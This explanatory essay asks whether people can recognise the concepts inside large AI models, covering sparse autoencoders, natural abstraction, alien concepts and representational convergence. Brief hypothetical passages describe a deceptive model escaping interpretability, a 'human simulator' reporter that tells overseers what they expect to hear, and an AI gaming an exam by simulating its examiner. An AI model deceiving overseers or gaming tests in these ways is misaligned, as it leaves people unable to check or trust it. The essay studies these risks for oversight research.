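# Whether humans can recognise the concepts that large AI models use, and which standards of explanation could scale

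## What it means to recognise a model's concept

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network is a long calculation governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs are good enough, and nobody writes down the method that the finished network follows. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares the weights to a compiled program for which no source code ever existed. He describes his field as an attempt to recover something like source code from them.

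Researchers usually accept part of such an explanation if it makes sense to a person who looks at it. This test works as long as networks use concepts that people can recognise. Whether large models do depends partly on what "recognise" means, since the word can mean quite different things.

A concept is a reusable unit of information that a person or a model uses to sort cases and solve tasks, whether or not there is a word for it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition, which requires a concept to help with some task and to be minimal, meaning free of irrelevant information. Its example is the concept of a beak. Someone who understands the concept can use it to identify birds, and can teach it to someone else, who can then do the same.

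### Features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer of the network computes a new list from earlier ones. These numbers, called activations, change with each input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. In many layers, researchers call each position in the list a neuron.

A list of 512 numbers also marks a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction in this space, that researchers take to stand for one concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activations as the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_1, W_2, \dots$ are the directions of the features and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the strengths with which they are active. Some older evidence comes from word embeddings, which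 are lists of numbers that stand for single words. Taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", as though gender were one direction and royalty another.

It is harder to define a feature in general. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties of the input that people can understand. They rejected this because AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands, and that ought to count as a feature. They provisionally defined features instead as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Olah says more bluntly that he does not want humans in the definition. People still have to judge later whether a particular feature is any good.

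Finding features is hard partly because some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

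Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple example in which a layer consists of a single number and has to record two features, each either present or absent. The first feature pushes the number up to 1 and the second pushes it down to −1. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, this happens once in ten thousand inputs, and the decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The scheme fails when the features are common. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on rarity when they trained small networks on artificial data. Given five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when features were usually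 present. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition may not be the right account of large models; *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it an initial theory that may yet be disproven. It is also not the only reason single neurons respond to several things. Such neurons remained when Bricken and colleagues removed superposition from test networks, because a network often predicts better by representing several features ambiguously than by representing one clearly and ignoring the rest.

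### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a human concept from a model's activations. The researcher picks the concept, collects inputs that do and do not show it, and trains the probe to tell their activations apart. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes a related method, TCAV, from a talk by Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. For example, people supply pictures of striped things, and the method finds a matching direction inside an image classifier. The researcher can then test whether the classifier's "zebra" output is sensitive to that direction.

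A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for, and a failed probe is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. In the one-number example, the best linear readout recovers half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are, but a slightly different decoder recovers nearly all of it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with no concept in mind. It is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For activations $x$ it produces the copy

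$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is the strength of feature $i$. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. The result is a large collection of unnamed directions. A person or another model then has to give each one a label, a short description in ordinary language of what the feature responds to.

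### The procedure on one feature

The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found when they trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024).

Human judgment shaped the method before there were any features to look at. The team chose a layer halfway through the model because they expected to find abstract features there. They used dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features and set $\lambda$ to 5, a setting at which dictionaries with a low training loss tended to contain features they could interpret. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructed activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals, and anything in the remainder gets no label.

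Using the dictionary, the researchers ranked texts by how strongly each one activated the feature and looked at examples from the top twenty. One mentions the huge park right next to the bridge, and another compares a different structure's colour to the bridge's. Most readers who know San Francisco would guess that the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Their guess depends on the concepts they already have and on the decision to look at the texts that activated the feature most strongly.

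A label should predict new cases. It lacks specificity if the feature is active when the concept is absent, and sensitivity if the feature is inactive when the concept is present. To test specificity, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model, rate about a thousand activating passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). People wrote the scale and checked some of the ratings by hand. Strong activations fitted the label well, while weaker ones included passages about other bridges and tourist sights. Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody had an unbiased way of generating text about a concept. As a basic check, the team fed the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature was the most active one every time. It also responded to photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

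Finally, they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recalls a version of the model that brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This step depends less on human judgement than the others, because the intervention changes the network's behaviour whatever anyone calls the feature. But someone still has to decide how strongly to activate the feature and whether the resulting output is "about" the bridge.

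The loop can correct a bad first guess. Another feature in the same model responded to a misspelt variable name in a Python program, so it seemed to represent typos. But it did not respond to a typo in English prose, and it did respond to division by zero and invalid arguments, so Templeton and colleagues interpreted it as representing errors in code. Strengthening the feature on a correct program made the model print an invented error message.

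*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the median passage that activates the bridge feature is rated irrelevant to the bridge on Templeton and colleagues' own scale. The post likens the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues reply, in effect, that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That seems right, but a commenter who made the same argument under the post also granted that removing the small activations does some damage. "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the feature well when it is most strongly active, but poorly most of the time.

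### The human-interpretable standard

The informal rule behind these steps is the human-interpretable standard: an explanation is good when a person finds that it makes sense. Bricken and colleagues first wanted a number, like the error scores that guide the rest of machine learning, and tried measuring the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data. They gave up the measure because it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed, so they were evidently already judging by human impressions. They settled on four checks: manual inspection ("Do the features seem interpretable?"), how often features fire, how accurate the copy is, and how well the method does on toy models with known answers. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues still had no agreed ground truth to optimise for.

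Elhage and colleagues want to break networks into parts so that a person can reason about a network without fitting all of it in their head. An explanation nobody can follow fails at that purpose, however accurate it is. This is a better argument for requiring explanations that people can understand than the lack of an alternative standard. But whether an explanation meets this standard depends on who is judging it. Bricken and colleagues report features that made no sense to them at first but that they understood after a closer look. They also picked features for detailed study partly because these were easy to analyse, as Templeton and colleagues did after them, so the famous examples are weak evidence about the typical feature.

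### Grades of recognition

A person can recognise a model's concept at three levels. The least demanding is naming it, which means attaching a label that other people understand. The next is predicting when it applies, by using an explanation to work out what the feature or the model will do on new inputs. How well people can do this is called simulatability, and audits of automatic labels measure something similar. The most demanding level is learning to use the concept to solve problems that the person could not solve before. Schut and colleagues applied this standard when they tested whether chess grandmasters could learn unnamed ideas from the program AlphaZero by studying its moves.

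Naming a concept and applying it correctly are separate abilities. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, describes the Korean word *jeong* as an affection between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. An English speaker who reads that description can name the concept but would probably misapply it for years. Grandmasters who study unexplained moves, by contrast, may come to use an idea they cannot name.

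Learning also depends on the learner and the teacher. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should teach users by tracking what they know and introducing concepts just beyond it. They accept that this needs a cooperative model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one.

A person can fully understand a concept without knowing whether the network uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a separate scale. At the lowest level, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. At a higher level, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the highest level, an account of the feature predicts effects it was not fitted to.

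### How recognition fails

An alien concept is one that a model uses and for which people have no ready word or idea. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suspect that one lay behind the 37th move of the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that surprised expert players. They want researchers to coin new words for such concepts. They concede that a long enough description in existing words may always do, but compare relying on one to having to describe a house at every mention instead of using the word. This is a fair reply, though it suggests that a missing word on its own is a fairly shallow obstacle.

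A deeper problem is that a concept may be too complex to hold in mind. Kim says that Go players can perhaps explain move 37 in hindsight, in pages of detail, without knowing how to generalise it. At the extreme, researchers can already inspect every number in a network's calculation, but nobody counts that as understanding it.

A model can have too many concepts for a person to review, even when each one is ordinary. Amodei says researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. One person spending a minute on each of 30 million features would need about 250 working years. Even then, the list of features would be incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

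The last failure is a label that seems right but is wrong. In 2017 OpenAI researchers reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write sentiment with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the neuron probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out. Researchers like finding human-like things in networks, so they may stop looking once a familiar word seems to fit. This is the most damaging failure for the human-interpretable standard because researchers with a plausible wrong label don't know they have failed, as they would if they were confused or overwhelmed, and so they report a success.

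### Two overlapping sets

Much of the later discussion uses a picture from Kim's 2022 talk, which AIhub summarises. Two overlapping circles show what humans represent (H) and what machines represent (M). The overlap, M∩H, is what both represent, H−M is what only humans represent, and M−H is what only machines represent. Kim puts move 37 in M−H. Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have tried to "shoehorn" all of M into the overlap.

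Researchers used saliency maps for years to highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In 2018 Kim and her colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which made its predictions meaningless, but the maps looked virtually the same.

The boundaries of the circles are less sharp than the drawing suggests. Hewitt and colleagues expect that most concepts in the overlap would, on careful inspection, differ between people and machines. The boundary also depends on the grade of recognition, since *jeong* lies inside an English speaker's circle if naming is enough and outside it if use is required. And H can grow, because a machine's concept moves into the overlap when people learn to use it. The drawing hardly shows two of the failures. A billion ordinary concepts could all lie in M∩H and still be far too many to review, and a wrong label amounts to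 placing a concept in the overlap when it belongs in M−H. A large overlap would therefore be good for interpretability, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone could check a model by reading its labels.

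## Theoretical arguments for shared and for alien concepts

Researchers argued about how far human and machine concepts overlap well before they could measure much of the overlap. The arguments still matter because measurements cover only existing models, and most of the worry is about more capable ones that don't exist yet.

### Olah's curve

Olah has a graph of how easily people might be able to interpret models as the models get stronger. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. In the graph, interpretability starts high, dips, climbs to a peak around human-level performance and then falls again. Hubinger warned that he was giving his own interpretation of Olah's views, but Olah called it a "pretty accurate description"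 of them in a comment on the post.

The reasoning has four steps:

1. The simplest models are easy to read. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient shows how much one input counts.
2. Somewhat larger models need concepts that they lack the capacity to express, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly track the real thing.
3. As capacity grows, the concepts become crisper and closer to the ones people use.
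4. Past human level, models move on to concepts that are still crisp but that people do not have.

If this is right, interpretability should help up to human level and perhaps a little way beyond it.

Olah's evidence was mainly for step 3, which researchers have since tested on people. He had found the image classifier InceptionV1 more interpretable than the older, weaker AlexNet. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, thought this was weak evidence. The better classifiers seemed to use near-human concepts, but nobody knew in detail how the networks built them. When researchers searched widely enough for the image that most activated a given neuron, they got bizarre, unrecognisable pictures. Filan also pointed out that a network's concepts could be familiar and still be hard to find. Human brains contain human concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring.

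Step 4 was an extrapolation. A commenter asked Olah where he would put AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go without studying human games. Olah said he could offer only "wild speculation" without spending a lot of time studying the program, but that it must have abstractions human players lack. He had already learned a surprising amount about telling dog breeds apart from ordinary image classifiers. He hoped that people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort. In the final fall of the curve, he likewise expected concepts that would be extremely useful to anyone who learned them but would take more and more work to learn.

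On that reading, the curve reflects the effort that understanding takes, and nothing on its right-hand side is strictly beyond people. Hubinger attributes the fall in interpretability to the use of an unaided human overseer. He suggests that interpretability might keep rising, or level off somewhere high, if the overseer had enough help from AI.

A more basic problem is that the graph puts all concepts on one scale from subhuman to superhuman, so a network that improves from one end to the other has to pass through human level. If concepts differ from one another in many ways at once, a network could move from concepts worse than ours to better ones through concepts that are about as useful as ours but quite unlike them. There would then be no reason to expect a peak at human level. Human level is also not a single point on the scale, since a program can beat every person at Go and be useless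 at everything else.

The University of Chicago essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers different kinds of concept separately. It argues that the final fall in Olah's curve is unlikely for perceptual concepts such as "dog", because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. It considers the fall very likely for theoretical concepts. People have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics since the ancient Greeks, but have kept much the same concept of a dog. The essay also predicts that AI will invent many concepts for particular purposes, much as people invented the pawn, which would have been useless before chess. These predictions are as speculative as Olah's curve, but they don't assume a single scale.

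### Natural abstraction

Whether a model could do without human concepts depends partly on how the world is structured. If trees have a lot in common and there are few borderline cases, then anyone who needs to make predictions about Earth has a reason to pick them out. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed this idea into the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its premise is that an environment contains summaries that are useful for predicting many different things. Capable learners with limited memory and computing power will tend to find those summaries. People and AI systems learn about the same environment, so their concepts should largely match.

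*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites some evidence that different minds form similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Different neural networks also seem to converge on similar representations, an idea known as the Platonic representation hypothesis. The paper's main contribution is a theorem about when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be expressible in terms of another's.

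Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and they make the same predictions about both. Each explains the connection between the observations with a latent variable (or latent), a quantity the agent infers rather than observes directly. The latent represents a concept. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

The mediation condition is that the latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common. For anyone who knows its value, learning $X_1$ gives no further help in predicting $X_2$:

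$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda].$$

The redundancy condition is that either observation is enough, on its own, to work out the latent:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Redundancy usually holds only approximately, so the theorem also covers cases where $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon$. Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about $\Lambda$ after seeing $X_i$. Temperature is an example of a natural latent. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either chunk reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no information about that of the other.

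The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Intuitively, Bob's latent must capture everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Alice can work out her latent from either observation, so it is part of this shared information, and Bob's latent must contain it.

Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. So for Alice's latent to be recoverable whatever Bob chooses, it must be recoverable from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

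In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. At the start, she considers every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. The majority result satisfies redundancy approximately, because the two batches usually agree about it.

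The batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is close to a half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the uncertain range is about 0.47 to 0.53, or 6% of the possible values. Carol has roughly one bit of uncertainty about what the other batch will show if the bias is in that range, and almost none otherwise, so her average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem's error bound is the mediation error, which is zero here, plus twice the redundancy error, so the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

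Someone who thinks in terms of bias can therefore translate "mostly heads" into their own terms almost perfectly. The reverse translation fails because "mostly heads" is consistent with a bias of either 0.6 or 0.9. For the same reason, the majority result does not satisfy mediation. Even if Carol knows that most flips were heads, she would learn a lot about the second batch from seeing 900 heads in the first. The majority result is therefore redundant but not a natural latent. If Alice and Bob both had natural latents for the same observations, they could translate in both directions.

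The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. People and models may well do so for trees or temperature, but the theorem does not cover a model that predicts something far better than any person, and alien concepts seem most likely in that case. Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given some value that can be determined from either one alone, which is a demanding condition. The theorem also does not show that minds will use natural latents where they do exist. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to do so, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, but they present this as an intuition.

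The theorem's biggest gap for interpretability is that it does not limit how complex a translation between concepts can be. When Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, Bob's determines the value of Alice's, but computing that value may be arbitrarily hard. Bob's latent may even be the raw data, in which case the theorem guarantees only that some calculation, however long, would extract Alice's concept from what Bob has seen. A complete list of the molecules in a gas and their speeds determines its temperature, but a person who had the list and no concept of temperature would not know how to work it out. Similarly, the product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but recovering them is hard enough that common encryption systems rely on it. A translation between a model's concept and human concepts could therefore exist, as the theorem requires, and still be far too complex for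 anyone to follow. The natural abstraction hypothesis also requires translations to be reasonably short, which the theorem does not establish.

### The case for alien contents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the opposite view in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He applies this even to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. He thinks its contents very likely would not translate well into human thinking, even if people could see past the numbers that make up the model.

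Yudkowsky gives no argument for this where he claims it, but the item before it supplies part of one, which is that words trace only the surface of human thought. Text therefore shows a model the products of thinking but leaves out most of the process, and a network that learns to match the products may do so by quite different means. The forum post *Some thoughts on human abstractions* adds that predicting text is a strange task that people are bad at. A language model has to predict computer log files as well as prose. It also receives text as tokens, and one common scheme has four unrelated tokens for the word "tree", depending on whether it is capitalised and whether a space comes before it. All the meanings of "tree" have to share those four tokens.

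These considerations show that a model need not think as people do. To conclude that it very likely doesn't, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that there are many good ways to predict human text and few of them use human concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis contradicts that premise. Evidence since 2022 also counts against the strongest version of his claim, that nothing inside the model translates well into human concepts. If that were true, Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature would be a remarkable coincidence. But their dictionaries did not capture everything in the activations, and what they missed could include alien concepts.

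In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) says that he and Yudkowsky differ mainly over natural abstraction. He gives Yudkowsky's view about a 10–20% chance of being right. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth expects interpretability to yield "at best, some weak correlative heuristics" that would not generalise well.

A commenter under Wentworth's post gives what seems a better argument for alien concepts than the one in *AGI Ruin*. The commenter argues that human concepts leave some prediction error, and that a powerful AI will aim for much less, which requires different concepts. These will be either fairly simple and unlike ours or very complex. The commenter still expects such an AI to understand people perfectly well, because it could represent the flawed human picture of the world alongside its own. The argument is persuasive where human predictions are poor, but it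 has little force for tasks like recognising dogs, where human concepts already leave hardly any errors to remove.

In his reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects concepts about actions to match ours less well, and reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings, to match least of all. An AI might have nothing like the concept "easy to understand", for example, because it has no such thing as effort. This view is far milder than the one in *AGI Ruin*, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to check a model's motives, since a model's concepts about its own goals and reasoning are among those he expects to match ours worst. Wentworth agrees that an AI would not apply such concepts to itself as people do, but he thinks it might still need the human versions to predict humans.

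### Ontology mismatch

Even a model that understands people well may not report what it knows in terms they can use. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, examines this problem. An ontology is the set of basic things and categories used to describe the world. In the report's main example of mismatched ontologies, people use rigid bodies and Newtonian fluids, while an AI uses atoms and the void.

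In this set-up, a predictor forecasts what some cameras will show, in whatever terms work best. A reporter then reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter on questions whose answers they know and hope it will answer other questions truthfully.

However, two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence and reports that. Their answers differ only where the person would be mistaken, and in those cases people cannot supply the right answers to train on.

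*Some thoughts on human abstractions* applies this to the concept "tree". People decide whether a thing is a tree by some procedure that a good enough fake can fool. Learning this procedure, mistakes included, helps a model predict what people do. Learning which things really are trees, in the sense that people would accept after studying enough biology, helps much less. Much of the author's remaining optimism rests on the possibility that "really a tree" is a natural enough category for the model to use anyway, or to translate easily from its own terms.

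The direct translator might be simpler to specify than the human simulator, which has to reproduce human errors. In theory, a fairly short list of correct answers to questions that people cannot yet answer would be enough to identify the translator. But a function with a short specification can require an enormous amount of computation, so the translator might still be very complicated when written as a neural network. Training could easily produce the human simulator instead.

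The same problem affects the labels that people give to features. Suppose researchers train a probe on examples that people have marked as trees or non-trees. The probe may find a direction that represents trees, or one that represents things people take to be trees. Researchers would label either one "tree", and either would pass every check that relies on the same people's judgement. This mistake can happen without an alien concept, since "what a person would call a tree" is easy to understand.

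As an extreme case of mismatch between AI and human concepts, Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. People exist somewhere in the model as patterns in the fields, but the AI's reasoning never uses the concept of a person. It could pass a written exam by simulating the examiner as a physical system and producing whatever marks on paper lead to a high grade. No real computer could do these calculations, and Wentworth does not expect strong AI to work like this. But the example shows that sensible answers in human terms are poor evidence that a model reasons in those terms.

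### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the hope that people can bridge such gaps as an explicit conjecture. They use "alien concept" more strictly than the earlier definition, to mean a concept that matters to the model's calculations and that people could not understand with any amount of effort or explanation. In Kim's drawing, these concepts would occupy part of M−H, and the rest of M−H would hold concepts that people could learn.

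The Principle of Explanatory Optimism has two versions. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, if that intelligence belongs to a certain class of explanatory complexity. The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, good concise explanations, memory devices and other tools.

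Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability, the search for step-by-step causal explanations of what happens inside a network, cannot succeed unless at least the weak version is true. The field tries to explain networks to people, which it cannot do if most of what drives a network's behaviour is incomprehensible to them. The argument is valid, but it gives no reason to think the weak version is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this and leave it to others to prove or refute the principle.

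Ayonrinde and Jaburi do suggest what a proof might look like. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Following the physicist David Deutsch, they wonder whether explanation works similarly, so that any mind above some threshold can understand whatever another such mind can explain. One weakness of this comparison is that someone could carry out every calculation in a network without understanding it. Universal explanation would have to mean more than universal computation, and they leave the definitions of both universal explanation and the complexity class to future work. If the class turned out to be "intelligences that people can understand", the strong version would be true but useless. The weak version needs a way to measure "most". They mention variance explained, but the small unexplained part could include a rare and dangerous behaviour.

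Mechanistic interpretability as a whole also depends less clearly on Explanatory Optimism than they suggest. They define a valid explanation in the field as one that concerns the network itself, refers to things that really exist in it, traces causes step by step and could turn out to be false. This definition doesn't require that a human can understand the explanation. An explanation could meet all four requirements and be too long for anyone to follow, but an AI-assisted overseer of the kind Hubinger has in mind could still use it. Explanatory Optimism is needed for the narrower goal of people understanding models for themselves.

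### Davidson and untranslatable schemes

An argument by the American philosopher Donald Davidson might support Explanatory Optimism. "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) attacks the view that different cultures or scientific eras could have sets of concepts that cannot be translated into each other. Davidson assumed that having a set of concepts goes with having a language, so to discover a completely different set, people would have to find a language that was largely true of the world but that they could not translate. But he thought that nobody can understand what it is for foreign sentences to be true independently of translating them. Someone who explains that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white has already translated it. So nothing could show that untranslatable noise was a language with alien concepts, and there would be no good reason to call it a language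 at all.

His separate argument about partial failures of translation was that people can interpret a speaker only by assuming that the speaker agrees with them about most things. They can then always describe a remaining difference as a difference of opinion, and there is no clear point at which it becomes a difference of concepts.

A commenter under Wentworth's post argues that an AI system whose concepts had nothing in common with ours could not learn from our books or equations. It would have to develop science from scratch, which would take experiments and a lot of time. Language models have learned from human writing, so their concepts are unlikely to be completely alien, though there may still be some that people cannot follow.

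Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose mental age never rises above nine. They have a language and get by well enough, but they could never understand general relativity. A philosopher among them who used Davidson's argument to conclude that no concepts were beyond their reach would be wrong, because ordinary adults have such concepts. Ordinary adults may be in the same position relative to some other mind.

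Nagel's reply seems right, and Davidson's argument is even weaker when applied to neural networks, because translation is not the only possible evidence that a network uses a concept. Researchers can remove a feature that nobody can name and see whether the network's predictions get worse. AlphaGo's 37th move helped to win the game whether or not anyone understood it. Nagel's example also counts against the strong version of Explanatory Optimism, since the people he imagines would presumably not understand relativity even with notebooks, good teachers and unlimited time.

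## Measured overlap between model and human representations

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world leads capable learners to the same concepts. If this is true, separately trained systems should represent the same pairs of things as similar. Researchers can test this without asking anyone to interpret a feature.

### Scoring similarity

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same items, record the list of numbers (the embedding) that each network produces for each item, and check whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both. They compare these relations between items because they can't match the networks' activations number by number, as the lists have different lengths and a given position has no fixed meaning. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use pictures paired with captions.

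Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in system A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for system B. The score over $n$ items is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k},$$

which is 1 if all the neighbours match and 0 if none do. Here is an invented case with six items and $k=2$:

| Item | Neighbours by photograph | Neighbours by caption | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
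| Robin | sparrow, penguin | sparrow, penguin | 1 |
| Sparrow | robin, penguin | robin, penguin | 1 |
| Penguin | submarine, salmon | sparrow, robin | 0 |
| Salmon | trout, submarine | trout, penguin | ½ |
| Trout | salmon, submarine | salmon, penguin | ½ |
| Submarine | salmon, trout | salmon, trout | 1 |

The score is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random choices would give $k/(n-1) = 0.4$ on average, so this is less impressive than it looks. The submarine's perfect score may also overstate the agreement, because both models have to pick two neighbours for it and the fish may be the least bad options.

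### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. It gives three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work for many tasks at once than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

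Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Models that did well on a standard set of visual tasks had similar neighbourhoods to one another, while weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, checking how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models, although it had learned only from text. The highest score was 0.16, well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance, but it means that on average fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a major difference.

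Huh and colleagues proved that certain learners converge in an idealised world where every observation preserves all the information about the event. Real captions and pictures lose some of that information. For example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues limit their argument to general-purpose systems, because a system built for one task might do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They add that researchers often try to build human-like AI, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

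"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares models with people on colour. It recovers roughly the layout of colours that people perceive, both from language models and from how often colours occur together in images. This is encouraging, but colour is a perceptual concept, and even pessimists expect a good match for perceptual concepts.

### How much of the agreement survives

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons, unrelated to shared concepts, why a similarity score can rise with model size. First, measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items, give unrelated embeddings a positive score that grows with the number of dimensions. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper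 models have more chances of a high score by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, repeated the whole analysis, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffled data would normally produce. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with its nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations converge on which items are neighbours, but not on distances or overall layout.

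Being neighbours in a small collection is weak evidence that two items are similar. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, and some are there only because nothing closer was available, such as a fish next to a submarine. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items and still used the ten nearest. The score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

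The larger collection did not eliminate agreement in general, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language also held steady when the team always used the nearest 1% of the collection. Even a score of 0.008 is far above chance, which is below one in a million here, but it means that fewer than one close neighbour in a hundred matches. Longer captions helped only up to about 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not seem to explain the whole gap.

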